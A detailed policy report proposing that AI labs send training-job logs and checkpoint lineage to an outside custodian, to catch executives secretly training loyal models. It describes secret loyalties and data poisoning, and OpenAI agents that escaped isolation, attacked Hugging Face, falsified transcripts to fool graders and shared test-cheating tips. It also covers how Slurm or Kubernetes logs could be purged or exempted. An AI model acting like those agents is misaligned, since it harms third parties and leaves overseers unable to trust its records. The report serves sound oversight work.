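# Keeping AI training job logs outside the lab's control

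## What the proposal is and the problem it answers

Companies that build large AI models train them on clusters, which are thousands of specialised chips wired together so that they can work on one task. Software on each cluster records which training jobs ran, who submitted them, when they started and stopped, and which saved model each one began from. By default the company controls that record. Under the proposal, the cluster would send a copy of each entry, as it is produced, to an outside body that the company's leadership could not dismiss. "Leadership" means the executives and controlling owners who can give orders to everyone inside the company. The proposal addresses the case in which these leaders are themselves tampering with a model.

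Suppose the chief executive of a leading lab wants the company's next model to secretly serve the executive's own interests. Shortly before release, the executive asks a trusted engineer to run a short extra training job overnight. The job starts from the latest saved version of the model, trains it on thousands of invented conversations in which the assistant favours the executive, and saves the result under the name of the version everyone expects to release. In the morning, the executive tells a system administrator to delete the job's log entry, citing a confidential project, and the administrator complies. Colleagues who become suspicious a year later find no record of the job in the log.

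The story is invented, but the training step is feasible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used a modest extra training job to give small open models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Audits limited to questioning the models mostly missed it.

### How a model is made, and what the cluster records

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first large run, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. This can occupy much of a cluster for months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no consistent way of behaving. Post-training, which is shorter and costs less, then shapes its behaviour, including what it refuses and whose instructions it puts first. Because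 a loyalty is a matter of behaviour, post-training is the obvious stage at which to add one.

During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at one moment. Checkpoints let them resume after a hardware failure or return to an earlier version. Later jobs start from a checkpoint and produce new ones. A finished model's checkpoint lineage is the record of which earlier checkpoint, data and code each checkpoint came from. In the invented case, the true lineage has one more step than the official one.

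A training job is a piece of work, submitted to a cluster, that creates or changes a model's weights. An engineer submits it to the scheduler, the software that queues jobs, assigns them to chips and records when they start and stop. The submission has to specify what the job is. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform that produces signed records of training, it consists of the model, the dataset and the training parameters. The scheduler needs some of this information to run the job, so some log of jobs exists even if nobody has planned for oversight.

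### Secret loyalties and other tampering

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to advance one person's or group's interests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, compares such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places these loyalties on two scales. Activation ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's own continuous reading of its situation, and behavior ranges from a single fixed action to whatever the model judges useful.

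Forethought worries most that AI systems could pass secret loyalties on to their successors. A chief executive could direct AI systems that already do the lab's research to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successor, until loyal systems reached the government or the army. The decisive training job might therefore run years before any ministry buys an AI system, on a model the lab never releases. There would be no record of that job if the log covered only released models, or if the custodian discarded it after a year or two.

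*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats secret loyalties as part of a wider group of attacks. It distinguishes model sabotage, in which an attacker makes a model less capable, from model subversion, in which an attacker embeds behaviour that serves the attacker's ends. Sabotage shows up in performance tests. Subversion ranges from a broad political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions, through backdoors that wait for a trigger phrase, to loyalties that need no trigger because the model schemes by itself. Banerjee and Aarne thought models at the time were not capable of this last kind but expected that they soon would be.

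The routes in matter more for a job log than the ends, because they leave different traces:

- **Poisoned pre-training data.** An attacker plants text on the public internet and hopes that the lab collects it. No inside access is necessary. The log would show an ordinary large run.
- **Poisoned post-training data.** This mostly requires an insider, who can study the lab's data filters and write examples that pass them. It also requires a training job, or the corruption of one that was going to run anyway.
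- **A model swap.** The attacker trains an altered model separately and puts it in the place of the legitimate one. The log would hold either an unexplained job or, if the training happened elsewhere, a model in service with no lineage behind it.
- **Direct edits to the weights.** Crude ones, such as setting numbers to zero or adding noise, stand out against the performance figures that developers save with each checkpoint.

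The executive in the example combines post-training poisoning with a swap, and a job log is well suited to that combination. Whoever reads the log may still not recognise the poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe one technique, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as inspector failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. But the log shows that a job took place and what went into it, so people with better methods can re-examine it later.

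### Why a lab's own security stops short of its leadership

Ordinary security works by giving each person less power than the person who checks them. Outsiders have to get past network defences. Junior staff cannot grant themselves permissions, colleagues review their code, and a security team reads the logs. An engineer who wants to erase a log entry must first get an administrator's rights, but the chief executive can simply tell the administrator to erase it, and can replace an administrator who refuses.

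Banerjee and Aarne make the same point about executives, who often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows. Insiders without that authority are also hard to defend against. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

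For now, the main obstacle to a plot by a lab's leaders is probably the number of people it would need. Forethought judged in 2025 that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty undetected would be very difficult because it required so much technical work. It expects this obstacle to weaken as AI systems take over AI research, since an executive could then have the work done without human witnesses. The shift has begun, at least in programming. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, who reported contributing only AI-written code in December 2025. Job logs are one possible way to detect a plot that colleagues would once have noticed.

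The seriousness of the threat is open to dispute. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest source of risk for secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne, who consider all kinds of attacks on models, rank nation-states as the likeliest attackers and call insiders moderately likely, though they single out executives for particular scrutiny. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, counting plots by heads of government as well as by companies, and called the number "very made up". A well-guarded log inside the lab would provide much of the protection needed against foreign hackers or a rogue engineer, so sending a copy outside is worthwhile mainly if the lab's leaders are plausible suspects.

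### What the lab would send, and what that would achieve

The system would write a log entry whenever a scheduler on any of the lab's clusters accepts, starts or ends a training job. The entry would identify who submitted the job, the chips, the starting checkpoint, the data and code, and the checkpoints produced, using fingerprints in place of secret material where necessary. A copy would go immediately to the custodian, an outside body that keeps the log, such as the lab's computing supplier, an auditor or a regulator. The lab's leadership could not dismiss the custodian or order it to delete or change anything. Sending the copy immediately matters because leadership could remove an entry while it was held only in the lab's own storage.

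Keeping the logs outside the lab's control would prevent the executive from erasing the record of the overnight run, though the run would still go ahead and produce the loyal model by morning. There are two reasons to think such a record is worth having anyway.

One reason to keep the logs outside the lab's control is deterrence. Forethought argues that many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards may prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could defeat them. An executive who knows that a log entry is already stored outside the lab has a worse opportunity than one who can alter or delete it afterwards. But the log deters only people who expect to be held accountable when it is read, so it would do little to deter someone confident of holding power before then.

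The other is evidence, since an investigator with the entry would know that an extra job ran, on which checkpoint, and whom to question. Davidson told AXRP that labs could go further and send a copy of the weights themselves to a safe outside enclave, where leaders could not delete them and examiners could test them years later with better techniques. The log would then show examiners which of the many saved models to test.

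### Where the idea comes from

The proposal combines parts that different people have asked for separately. Forethought wants labs to share who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. The full version would go to trusted recipients, including employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors, and the public would get a redacted version. Forethought also wants security protections that hold against the most senior insiders. Its suggestions include dividing development among separate teams, having several people review all code, and taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and saving it in "multiple safe places".

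The report's recommendations leave out a good deal. The passage on computing power mainly concerns what finished systems are doing and covers training jobs only by extension. The report also proposes stricter safeguards for work that uses large amounts of computing power, which makes sense for some dangers but would miss a small post-training job. It asks that auditors have deep enough access to verify what a lab shares, but does not explain how they would discover an omission. It also does not say who would control the safe places it calls for, and a lab's leadership could get into any that are inside the lab. Davidson acknowledged to AXRP that the recommendations were very high-level and left open which bodies should receive what.

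According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but those that no one can remove alone, such as government oversight, are more promising. Keeping the job log with an outside custodian is meant to make it similarly hard to remove. A leader could still cut the feed, but the entries already sent would survive, and the custodian would see that the feed had stopped.

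Banerjee and Aarne are more specific about which records to keep. They call for tamper-proof logs, cryptographically signed records of each checkpoint with its data sources and settings, and approval by several people before a new model goes into service. They also call for an independent check that the model matches an authorised checkpoint. Their fullest version would save the weights, the data batch and much else at every step of training, which they concede would probably overwhelm storage. They say less about who should hold these records. Requiring approval by several people is a strong obstacle to one rogue engineer, but it is less effective against an executive to whom every approver reports.

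Others have proposed similar records for different purposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry that would let states check one another. Data center operators would record enough detail about each training run to repeat it, which the paper rates as feasible within a year. But where a lab owns its data center, the company keeping the registry would also be the one being checked. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) provides working software for a tamper-evident ledger of training and deployment that auditors and regulators could use. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, centralised records of the company's critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of tampering by insiders. This is the closest a leading lab has come to committing to such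 a record, but the public roadmap does not include a commitment to give anyone outside the company a copy.

### Four questions about any such log

Whether an outside log would catch the executive depends on four things, and success on one says little about the others.

1. **Can anyone alter the copy?** Once the entry has arrived, the executive might bribe someone at the custodian, break into its systems, or claim that the entry was a mistake and ask for a correction.
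2. **Is anything missing?** This is completeness, the property that every job that ran has an entry. A custodian can guard perfectly what it receives and still hold nothing about a job that ran on machines outside the scheduler's reach.
3. **Are the entries accurate?** The executive may let the job into the log under a dull description, with the wrong dataset attached. The same doubt hangs over Davidson's enclave. The host of AXRP, Daniel Filan, objected that someone must confirm that the weights a lab hands over are the ones it is running. Davidson replied that comparing fingerprints would do it, provided the lab fingerprints the real thing, and conceded that this leaves room for manoeuvre.
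4. **Who reads them?** Forethought points out that technical staff fine-tune models all the time in the course of research, so the executive's job would arrive among a great many innocent ones that look like it. Somebody has to know the lab's habits well enough to find it odd that an engineer from another team retrained the flagship model the night before release, and has to be free to ask why.

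## What happens when the lab holds the only copy

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers tried to reconstruct a serious incident at OpenAI from records that the company had selected and supplied. Their experience is the best recent evidence of how much outsiders can learn when a lab holds the only full copy of the records. The incident involved misbehaving AI agents, and nobody had accused the company's leaders of secretly training a model. But the researchers had to work out what was missing from the records they were given, and anyone investigating the executive's overnight job would have to do the same.

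The incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI server. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated alongside a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

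Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. So records outside OpenAI's control helped establish what had happened before any investigator arrived.

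### Six days with the company's records

The researchers visited OpenAI three times, totalling six days, between the end of July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit and invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and after 13 July they broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation did not cover either of these, or the quality of OpenAI's internal inquiry.

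The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. It gave them a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a collection of transcripts, each showing what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for keywords associated with the break-in. A search like that mostly finds the steps a company already knows about. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had.

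Even the larger set showed only roughly when each agent started and stopped, not when each action took place. OpenAI told METR that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when the actions happened. The researchers instead estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, filling in the steps between. Most estimates they could test were within a minute of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large would matter in the executive's case, where an investigator would want to know whether the extra job ran before or after the model's final safety tests. A scheduler that records the time of each entry and sends a copy out immediately would avoid the problem.

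OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR stated that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers cannot check this themselves.

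### Measuring what was missing

The researchers' method for estimating how complete their data was is the most useful part of the investigation for designing a job log. They compared the transcripts with the message board, because they could not find missing transcripts by studying only the ones they had. When an agent posted a message, the board kept it, and the agent's transcript should have recorded the posting. A message with no matching action in the transcripts therefore indicated that a transcript, or part of one, was missing.

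On the third visit the check went as follows:

1. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
2. For each message, an AI system searched all the transcripts for the action that had written it.
3. The researchers counted the matches. The AI system had found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it had found the agent but not the action, in most cases because the transcript broke off early or had lost a stretch when the agent's working environment reset. It could not find the author of the remaining message.

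METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate that 3–4% of the activity was lost to resets is consistent with this. But the sample was small. With 93 matches out of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

The same kind of check had given a much worse result for the first set of transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. In a sample of 100 messages drawn during the second visit, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

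METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming, and the company responded by supplying the larger set. But the researchers didn't learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of some transcripts. Until then, they had been missing most of the evidence and didn't know of an important reason to doubt the rest.

### Why a second record helps

This method works for any activity that leaves two records. If one contains a fair sample of events and the other is supposed to contain all of them, the share of sampled events that also appear in the second record estimates how complete it is. Auditors do something similar when they compare a firm's ledger with its bank statements. For training jobs, the record to compare with the lab's log might be the electricity the chips used or the data center's bill.

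To test whether a record is complete, an auditor has to draw the sample from a different record. METR also built a set of messages by starting from the transcripts, and noted that this approach could not have revealed missing transcripts. Similarly, an auditor who picked entries from a lab's job log and confirmed that each job had run would learn nothing about jobs missing from the log.

The records also have to be independent. If the person who deletes a log entry can also delete the matching electricity reading, the job disappears from both records and the log still looks complete. METR's two records, a message board and agent transcripts, were only partly independent. Different systems produced them, so accidental gaps were unlikely to coincide, but OpenAI held both. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had enough control over the underlying systems that they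 could feasibly have edited messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign otherwise. Leaders who wanted to hide an agent could have removed both its messages and its transcript before handing over the records.

Sampling is also much better at finding large gaps than small ones. If a lab ran 10,000 jobs and its leaders erased one entry, a random check of 100 jobs would have a 1% chance of including the erased one. METR had to sample because each match required a long search through difficult material. Job records are shorter and more regular, so a computer could probably compare all of them, which would be necessary to catch a single overnight job.

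### Two accounts of the same tampering

About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained some falsified records of agents' tool use. The cases it found were obvious, small-scale tests, though it could not exclude subtler ones. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors read different logs from the ones METR received. But someone with only OpenAI's statement would have had no reason to suspect that falsified records had reached METR's data.

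OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its own models. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which they had missed, possibly because it was receiving little traffic. They had missed it even though OpenAI had strong reasons to find it quickly. A complete record of checkpoint lineage would have given staff a list to work from, so a lab could benefit from keeping one even if its leaders are honest.

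### The terms of access

Critics objected that the investigation was not really independent. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR depend on the labs for access, so they have to consider how hard they can press without losing it.

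Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he requested. He did not accept supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" as a substitute. Two experts told Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony.

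METR said that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. It also accepted a narrower inquiry than it had recommended in a proposal published the day before the agreement. The agreed scope left out the proposal's question of whether such behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

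This was a reasonable bargain for an organisation with no legal right to enter. The likely alternative was no outside investigation, and the investigation produced findings that OpenAI's own report lacks. But the bargain depends on the company being willing to invite investigators in. Executives who had secretly trained a model to serve them would have no reason to do that. A custodian with its own copy of the log could read it without an invitation.

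The investigation is weak evidence about what such executives might do. The records were agent transcripts, many of them millions of words long, while a job log would be shorter and easier to check. AI agents did the tampering, mainly to fool an automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. An executive would be trying to deceive people, and could give orders to the staff who keep the logs. The investigation is better evidence about how much a cooperative lab can leave out by accident.

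### A record that OpenAI did not hold

Another incident, which became public in September 2026, shows that outsiders can reconstruct what agents did from a record the lab does not control. For about two months, OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. Nolan reported that OpenAI had not disclosed this and had confirmed it only after a Reuters story. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had pieced the episode together, finding more than 15,000 edits by agents on the site, and did not need OpenAI to approve its dates or text.

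The wiki was a less detailed source than METR's transcripts. The researchers could read what the agents had posted, but they had to infer from clues such as account names that the agents were OpenAI's. They also had to guess when the company found out, based on visits linked to OpenAI shortly before the activity stopped. Similarly, an outside copy of a job log would be sparse, with little to explain why anyone ran a job, but outsiders could learn from it that something had happened and what to ask about.

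After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents, and one of them said the company refused to answer. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI under the EU's AI Act, but would not say when. So a regulator may hold important information without the public or other governments knowing, which matters when choosing a custodian.

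### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic plans to centralise records of its critical AI development, aiming for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. This would solve some of the problems METR ran into. If the company routinely keeps comprehensive records, it will not have to guess afterwards which keywords will find the relevant ones. And if the records are in one place, an investigator will not have to request one dataset after another. One of Anthropic's reasons for the plan is to ensure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated training, which is very close to the purpose of the job log proposed here.

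Anthropic intends to have AI read and analyse the records. The METR investigation shows why this is necessary and why it is risky. The three investigators could not read some 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also could not rule out that the model had lied.

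If a lab searches its logs with a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive, the model might leave out the training job that made it loyal. An outside custodian could run the search with a different company's model.

Central records also need strong protection, since an attacker would need to corrupt only one system. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR argued that companies should treat tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

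Better security would still leave the records in the company's hands. Anthropic plans to monitor human insiders too, but its leaders would have authority over the people who run the analysis and decide which activities count as "critical". A short post-training job might not seem critical to anyone except the person who ordered it. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so many people would know if leaders quietly dropped the goal, but they would not have a copy of the records. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, who might see more but would still be reading the company's copy.

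Anthropic can also change its goals, and has done so several times. In October 2026 it retired a goal under which it had checked a representative sample of its post-training data for consistency with the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Existing reviews were already catching everything the check found, so the company stopped running it routinely. That is a sensible use of staff time if everyone in charge is honest. But the executive would create a loyal model by poisoning post-training data, and here a lab stopped one check on such data for ordinary reasons. Anthropic announced the change publicly and kept the "eyes on everything" goal in the same update.

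OpenAI has published plans that overlap with Anthropic's. Since the Hugging Face attack, it has been building a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems and expanding its automated review of models' reasoning and actions, including during training. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the review finds something worrying. OpenAI says its current review would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

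These plans are mainly for catching misbehaving models quickly. Like Anthropic's, they don't name anyone outside the lab to hold the records. The stated goal is for the automated review to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools. The executive's overnight job trains a model on invented conversations and needs no tools, so it could fall outside that review.

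## What the log contains: jobs, submissions and checkpoint lineage

A useful log would combine the scheduler's record of each job, a submission record of the job's code, settings, data and approval, and the checkpoint lineage. Ordinary cluster software produces the scheduler record by default. The other two take extra work, and no standard format seems to cover all three.

### What a scheduler writes down

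Slurm is an open-source scheduler that many research clusters use. The manual page for its record-reading command, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than a hundred fields. The most useful ones might look like this for the executive's overnight job, with invented values:

| Slurm field | Entry | What it can show about intent |
|---|---|---|
| JobID, SLUID | 481207, plus an identifier unique to this run | Nothing, but they single out one run |
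| JobName | eval_cleanup | Almost nothing, since the submitter chooses it |
| User, Account | An engineer from another team; the safety-testing account | Whom to question, and about which project |
| Submit, Start, End | 23:41, 23:52, 05:17 | Whether the job followed the final safety tests |
| AllocTRES, NodeList | 64 chips on eight named machines | The scale: ample for fine-tuning, far too small for pre-training |
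| State, ExitCode | Completed, 0 | That the job ended without reporting an error, so a new checkpoint probably exists |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir | The full command and the folder it ran in | Possibly a great deal, if the command names the checkpoint and data files |

The times and the chip count give about 347 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). But the log has no field for the model, because Slurm handles a training job like any other program. The script that launched the job would contain more detail, but Slurm saves the script and the job's environment settings only if an administrator has turned on the option for each.

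Administrators can also change or remove Slurm's records. They can edit a job's comment and one version of its exit code after the job has finished. According to *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD's guide to the database settings, Slurm never purges job records by default, but an administrator can have it purge everything older than, say, 12 hours. Slurm archives the purged records only if someone has configured it to. So the executive's administrator could remove an incriminating entry by purging all the old records with it. Colleagues might notice that the records had gone, but a shortage of storage would be a believable excuse.

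Other clusters run jobs through Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and manages programs across many machines. Its audit log records requests to the cluster's central server, such as a request to start a program. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* lists the fields, including the authenticated user, the action, its object and the time the request arrived. If one user acts as another through Kubernetes' impersonation feature, the entry names both. The entry would not show that an engineer had logged in with a colleague's password. The documentation also warns that some fields, including the name of the user's software, come from the user's machine and may be false.

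Kubernetes can already stream this log to an outside address, which makes it the nearest thing in ordinary cluster software to the feed proposed here. The settings described in Kubernetes' *Auditing* suggest several ways such a feed could fail:

- In the default streaming mode, the server sends events in batches and waits up to 30 seconds to fill one. If events arrive faster than it can send them and overflow a buffer of 10,000, it drops some.
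- A policy file determines which events the server records. Without that file it records none.
- A rule in the file can exempt a named user. An administrator could exempt the engineer for one night and never touch an existing entry.

A stricter mode makes the server refuse any request whose arrival it fails to log. If a lab used this mode with a policy that covers arrivals, it could not start a job through Kubernetes while the feed was down. The custodian would also need the policy file and every change to it, since a new exemption might be the only trace of a job missing from the log.

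### What the submission should add

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer should record about a training run, including the identity and hash of each dataset, how the run sampled from it, the exact version of the code, and the surrounding software. The list also covers settings such as the learning rate and random seed, the type of chip, and hashes of the run's own logs and outputs. It comes from a position paper with no measurements, but it is a good starting point. To help with secret loyalties, it also needs to include the reward definition and the approver.

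The code version and settings are useful mainly for repeating the job. They prove little about intent, because an engineer can add a loyalty through the training data while using the same fine-tuning code that the lab uses every day.

A hash can show what data a training run used only if the lab keeps the data and an investigator can open it. Aguirre and Millet (2024) note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that checking a data hash requires access to the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly cautions that mathematical proofs that a training run followed its stated procedure mean little without credible claims about the data. If the executive deletes the invented conversations, the log holds the hash of a file that nobody can read. The executive still could not pass off an innocent dataset as the original, because its hash would not match the one in the log. A rule that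 labs must keep training data for some years would also make a missing dataset a breach that an investigator could act on.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the reward definition determines which ones to reinforce. A definition that gives extra points for favouring the executive would be strong evidence that the bias was intended. But many labs use another model as the scorer, and the preference may then be in that model's instructions or weights. The submission should therefore include the scoring code, the instructions and the hash of the scoring model.

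The approver's signature shows that someone's credentials authorised the job, but not that the approver read the data or felt free to refuse. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), which proposes a way to organise evidence about AI agents' work, warns against treating signed records of this kind as automatic proof of human authority or of safety. The signature would still give an investigator a second person to question.

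Submitters also get such lists wrong by accident. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites evidence from ordinary software, where build tools rely on declared lists of the files they depend on. One testing technique found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. A tool called Rattle ignores the declared list and traces the files that the build actually opens. Logging software could likewise trace the files that a training job reads and hash them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* also describes a tool that labels each item in its inventory as declared, inferred or unresolved. An investigator could use those labels to see which entries rest only on the submitter's word.

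### Lineage as a graph

Model developers already describe training as a series of steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has three stages for the base model, including pre-training and mid-training, which uses a smaller and more selective set of data. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. A simplified lineage for the lab's flagship model might look like this, with each invented hash cut to four characters:

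| Step | Parent checkpoint | Data | Code and settings | Resulting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 19fa | 60b2 | 3e7d |
| Mid-training | 3e7d | 8c05 | 60b9 | b218 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | b218 | 47ee | d113 | 5f90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5f90 | 0a6c | d2f4 | a41f |
| Release | a41f | None | None | a41f |

The release step involves no training, so the weights and their hash stay the same. Anyone with the released file can hash it, find a41f in the last column, and follow the parents back to the base model.

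The records themselves can also have hashes, which makes the history harder to rewrite. For each step, the software computes

r = H(p, d, c, w)

where H is the hash function, p is the hash of the parent's record, d is the hash of the data, c is the hash of the code and settings, and w is the hash of the new weights. If someone later altered the mid-training entry, its r would change, and so would the r of every later step. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, reports a shift from editable logs towards linked records of this kind, known as Merkle directed acyclic graphs.

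Suppose that the engineer takes a41f, trains it overnight on machines that the log does not cover, and saves the result under the file name that the release team expects. The new file's hash is e90b. The release entry still lists a41f, and the file name and date look right. But an investigator who hashes the weights in service gets e90b, which is not in the last column, so the released weights have no recorded parent.

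This would prove that the record is incomplete or that someone swapped the file. It would not show what the engineer did, since a hash changes completely whether the job altered one weight or all of them. The investigator could compare e90b with the saved checkpoints weight by weight. A short fine-tuning job usually moves the weights only a little, so a close match with a41f would suggest that a41f is the true parent. If the job had gone through the scheduler and into the log, an extra row would list a41f as the parent, e90b as the result and the hash of an unfamiliar dataset, so the investigator would know which data to demand.

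Honest releases can also leave weights with no recorded parent. Before release, developers often store the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. This step, called quantization, changes the hash. The log needs an entry for it, or many honest releases would have unexplained hashes and the executive's file would not stand out. Quantization also gives attackers a chance to tamper with the weights. A draft specification by Sharif for signing AI models cites an 88.7% success rate for attacks that planted malicious weights in quantized models, which passed all standard security checks. The draft covers signatures for both full-precision and quantized weights.

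A lab could check lineage before release rather than wait for an investigator. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that examines a model's records and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. A gate that quarantined any weights without a complete line of parents would stop e90b, unless the executive ordered staff to override it. The log should then record the override.

### Where a single line of parents breaks down

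Real models have more complicated lineages than the one in the table. *Olmo 3* describes separate Think and Instruct models, along with a version that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These branches are easy to record because each checkpoint still has one parent. But developers sometimes merge checkpoints by averaging their weights, so the record needs room for several parents and the proportion each contributed. Merging involves no training data and can run on ordinary processors, so a log that covered only AI chips might miss it. An engineer could train the loyalty into a side model and then merge that model into the flagship.

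Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The teacher is a different kind of parent because its behaviour can pass to the student without any of its weights. The student may start from random weights or an unrelated checkpoint, so if the record listed only that starting checkpoint, a loyal teacher would not appear in the student's ancestry.

The same gap exists when one model writes training data for another. A hash identifies the finished dataset but not the model that wrote it, so each dataset needs its own lineage, including that model's hash and the instructions it received. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its practice answers while the job runs, so the lab can hash the prompts at the start but can hash the answers only as they appear. Human labelling also changes datasets over time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps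 and ML Production* describes LIFEDATA, a system that keeps matched versions of the data, the labelling work, information about the labellers, and the checkpoints.

Restarts split a long training run into several shorter ones. When Slurm puts an interrupted job back in the queue, it resets the submission time and gives the new run a new unique identifier. The standard command then displays only the latest run unless the user asks for duplicates. Someone could alter the saved checkpoint between the crash and the restart, and the log would still appear to show one continuous job. To catch this, the software should hash the checkpoint when the first run saves it and again when the second run loads it.

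When a lab deletes a checkpoint, only its hash remains. An investigator could see that a41f had existed but could not test it or compare it with e90b. Labs have an innocent reason to delete checkpoints, because they take up a lot of storage. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release of more than 500 intermediate checkpoints from the first generation of Olmo models, one for every 1,000 training steps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts the number for the next generation in the thousands. At two bytes per weight, 500 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 7 terabytes, while their hashes fit in 16 kilobytes. A reasonable compromise would be to record every hash but keep only the first and last checkpoints of each job. An investigator could then compare a41f and e90b from the overnight job.

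### Who signs the records

Several existing tools produce signed records of how a model or program was made. Many of them issue a bill of materials, which is a structured list of components. In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, announced a model-signing specification that verifies only finished models. At the time, the foundation still planned to add details such as training data sources and hardware. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats signatures that link models to their ancestors as the second of three maturity levels.

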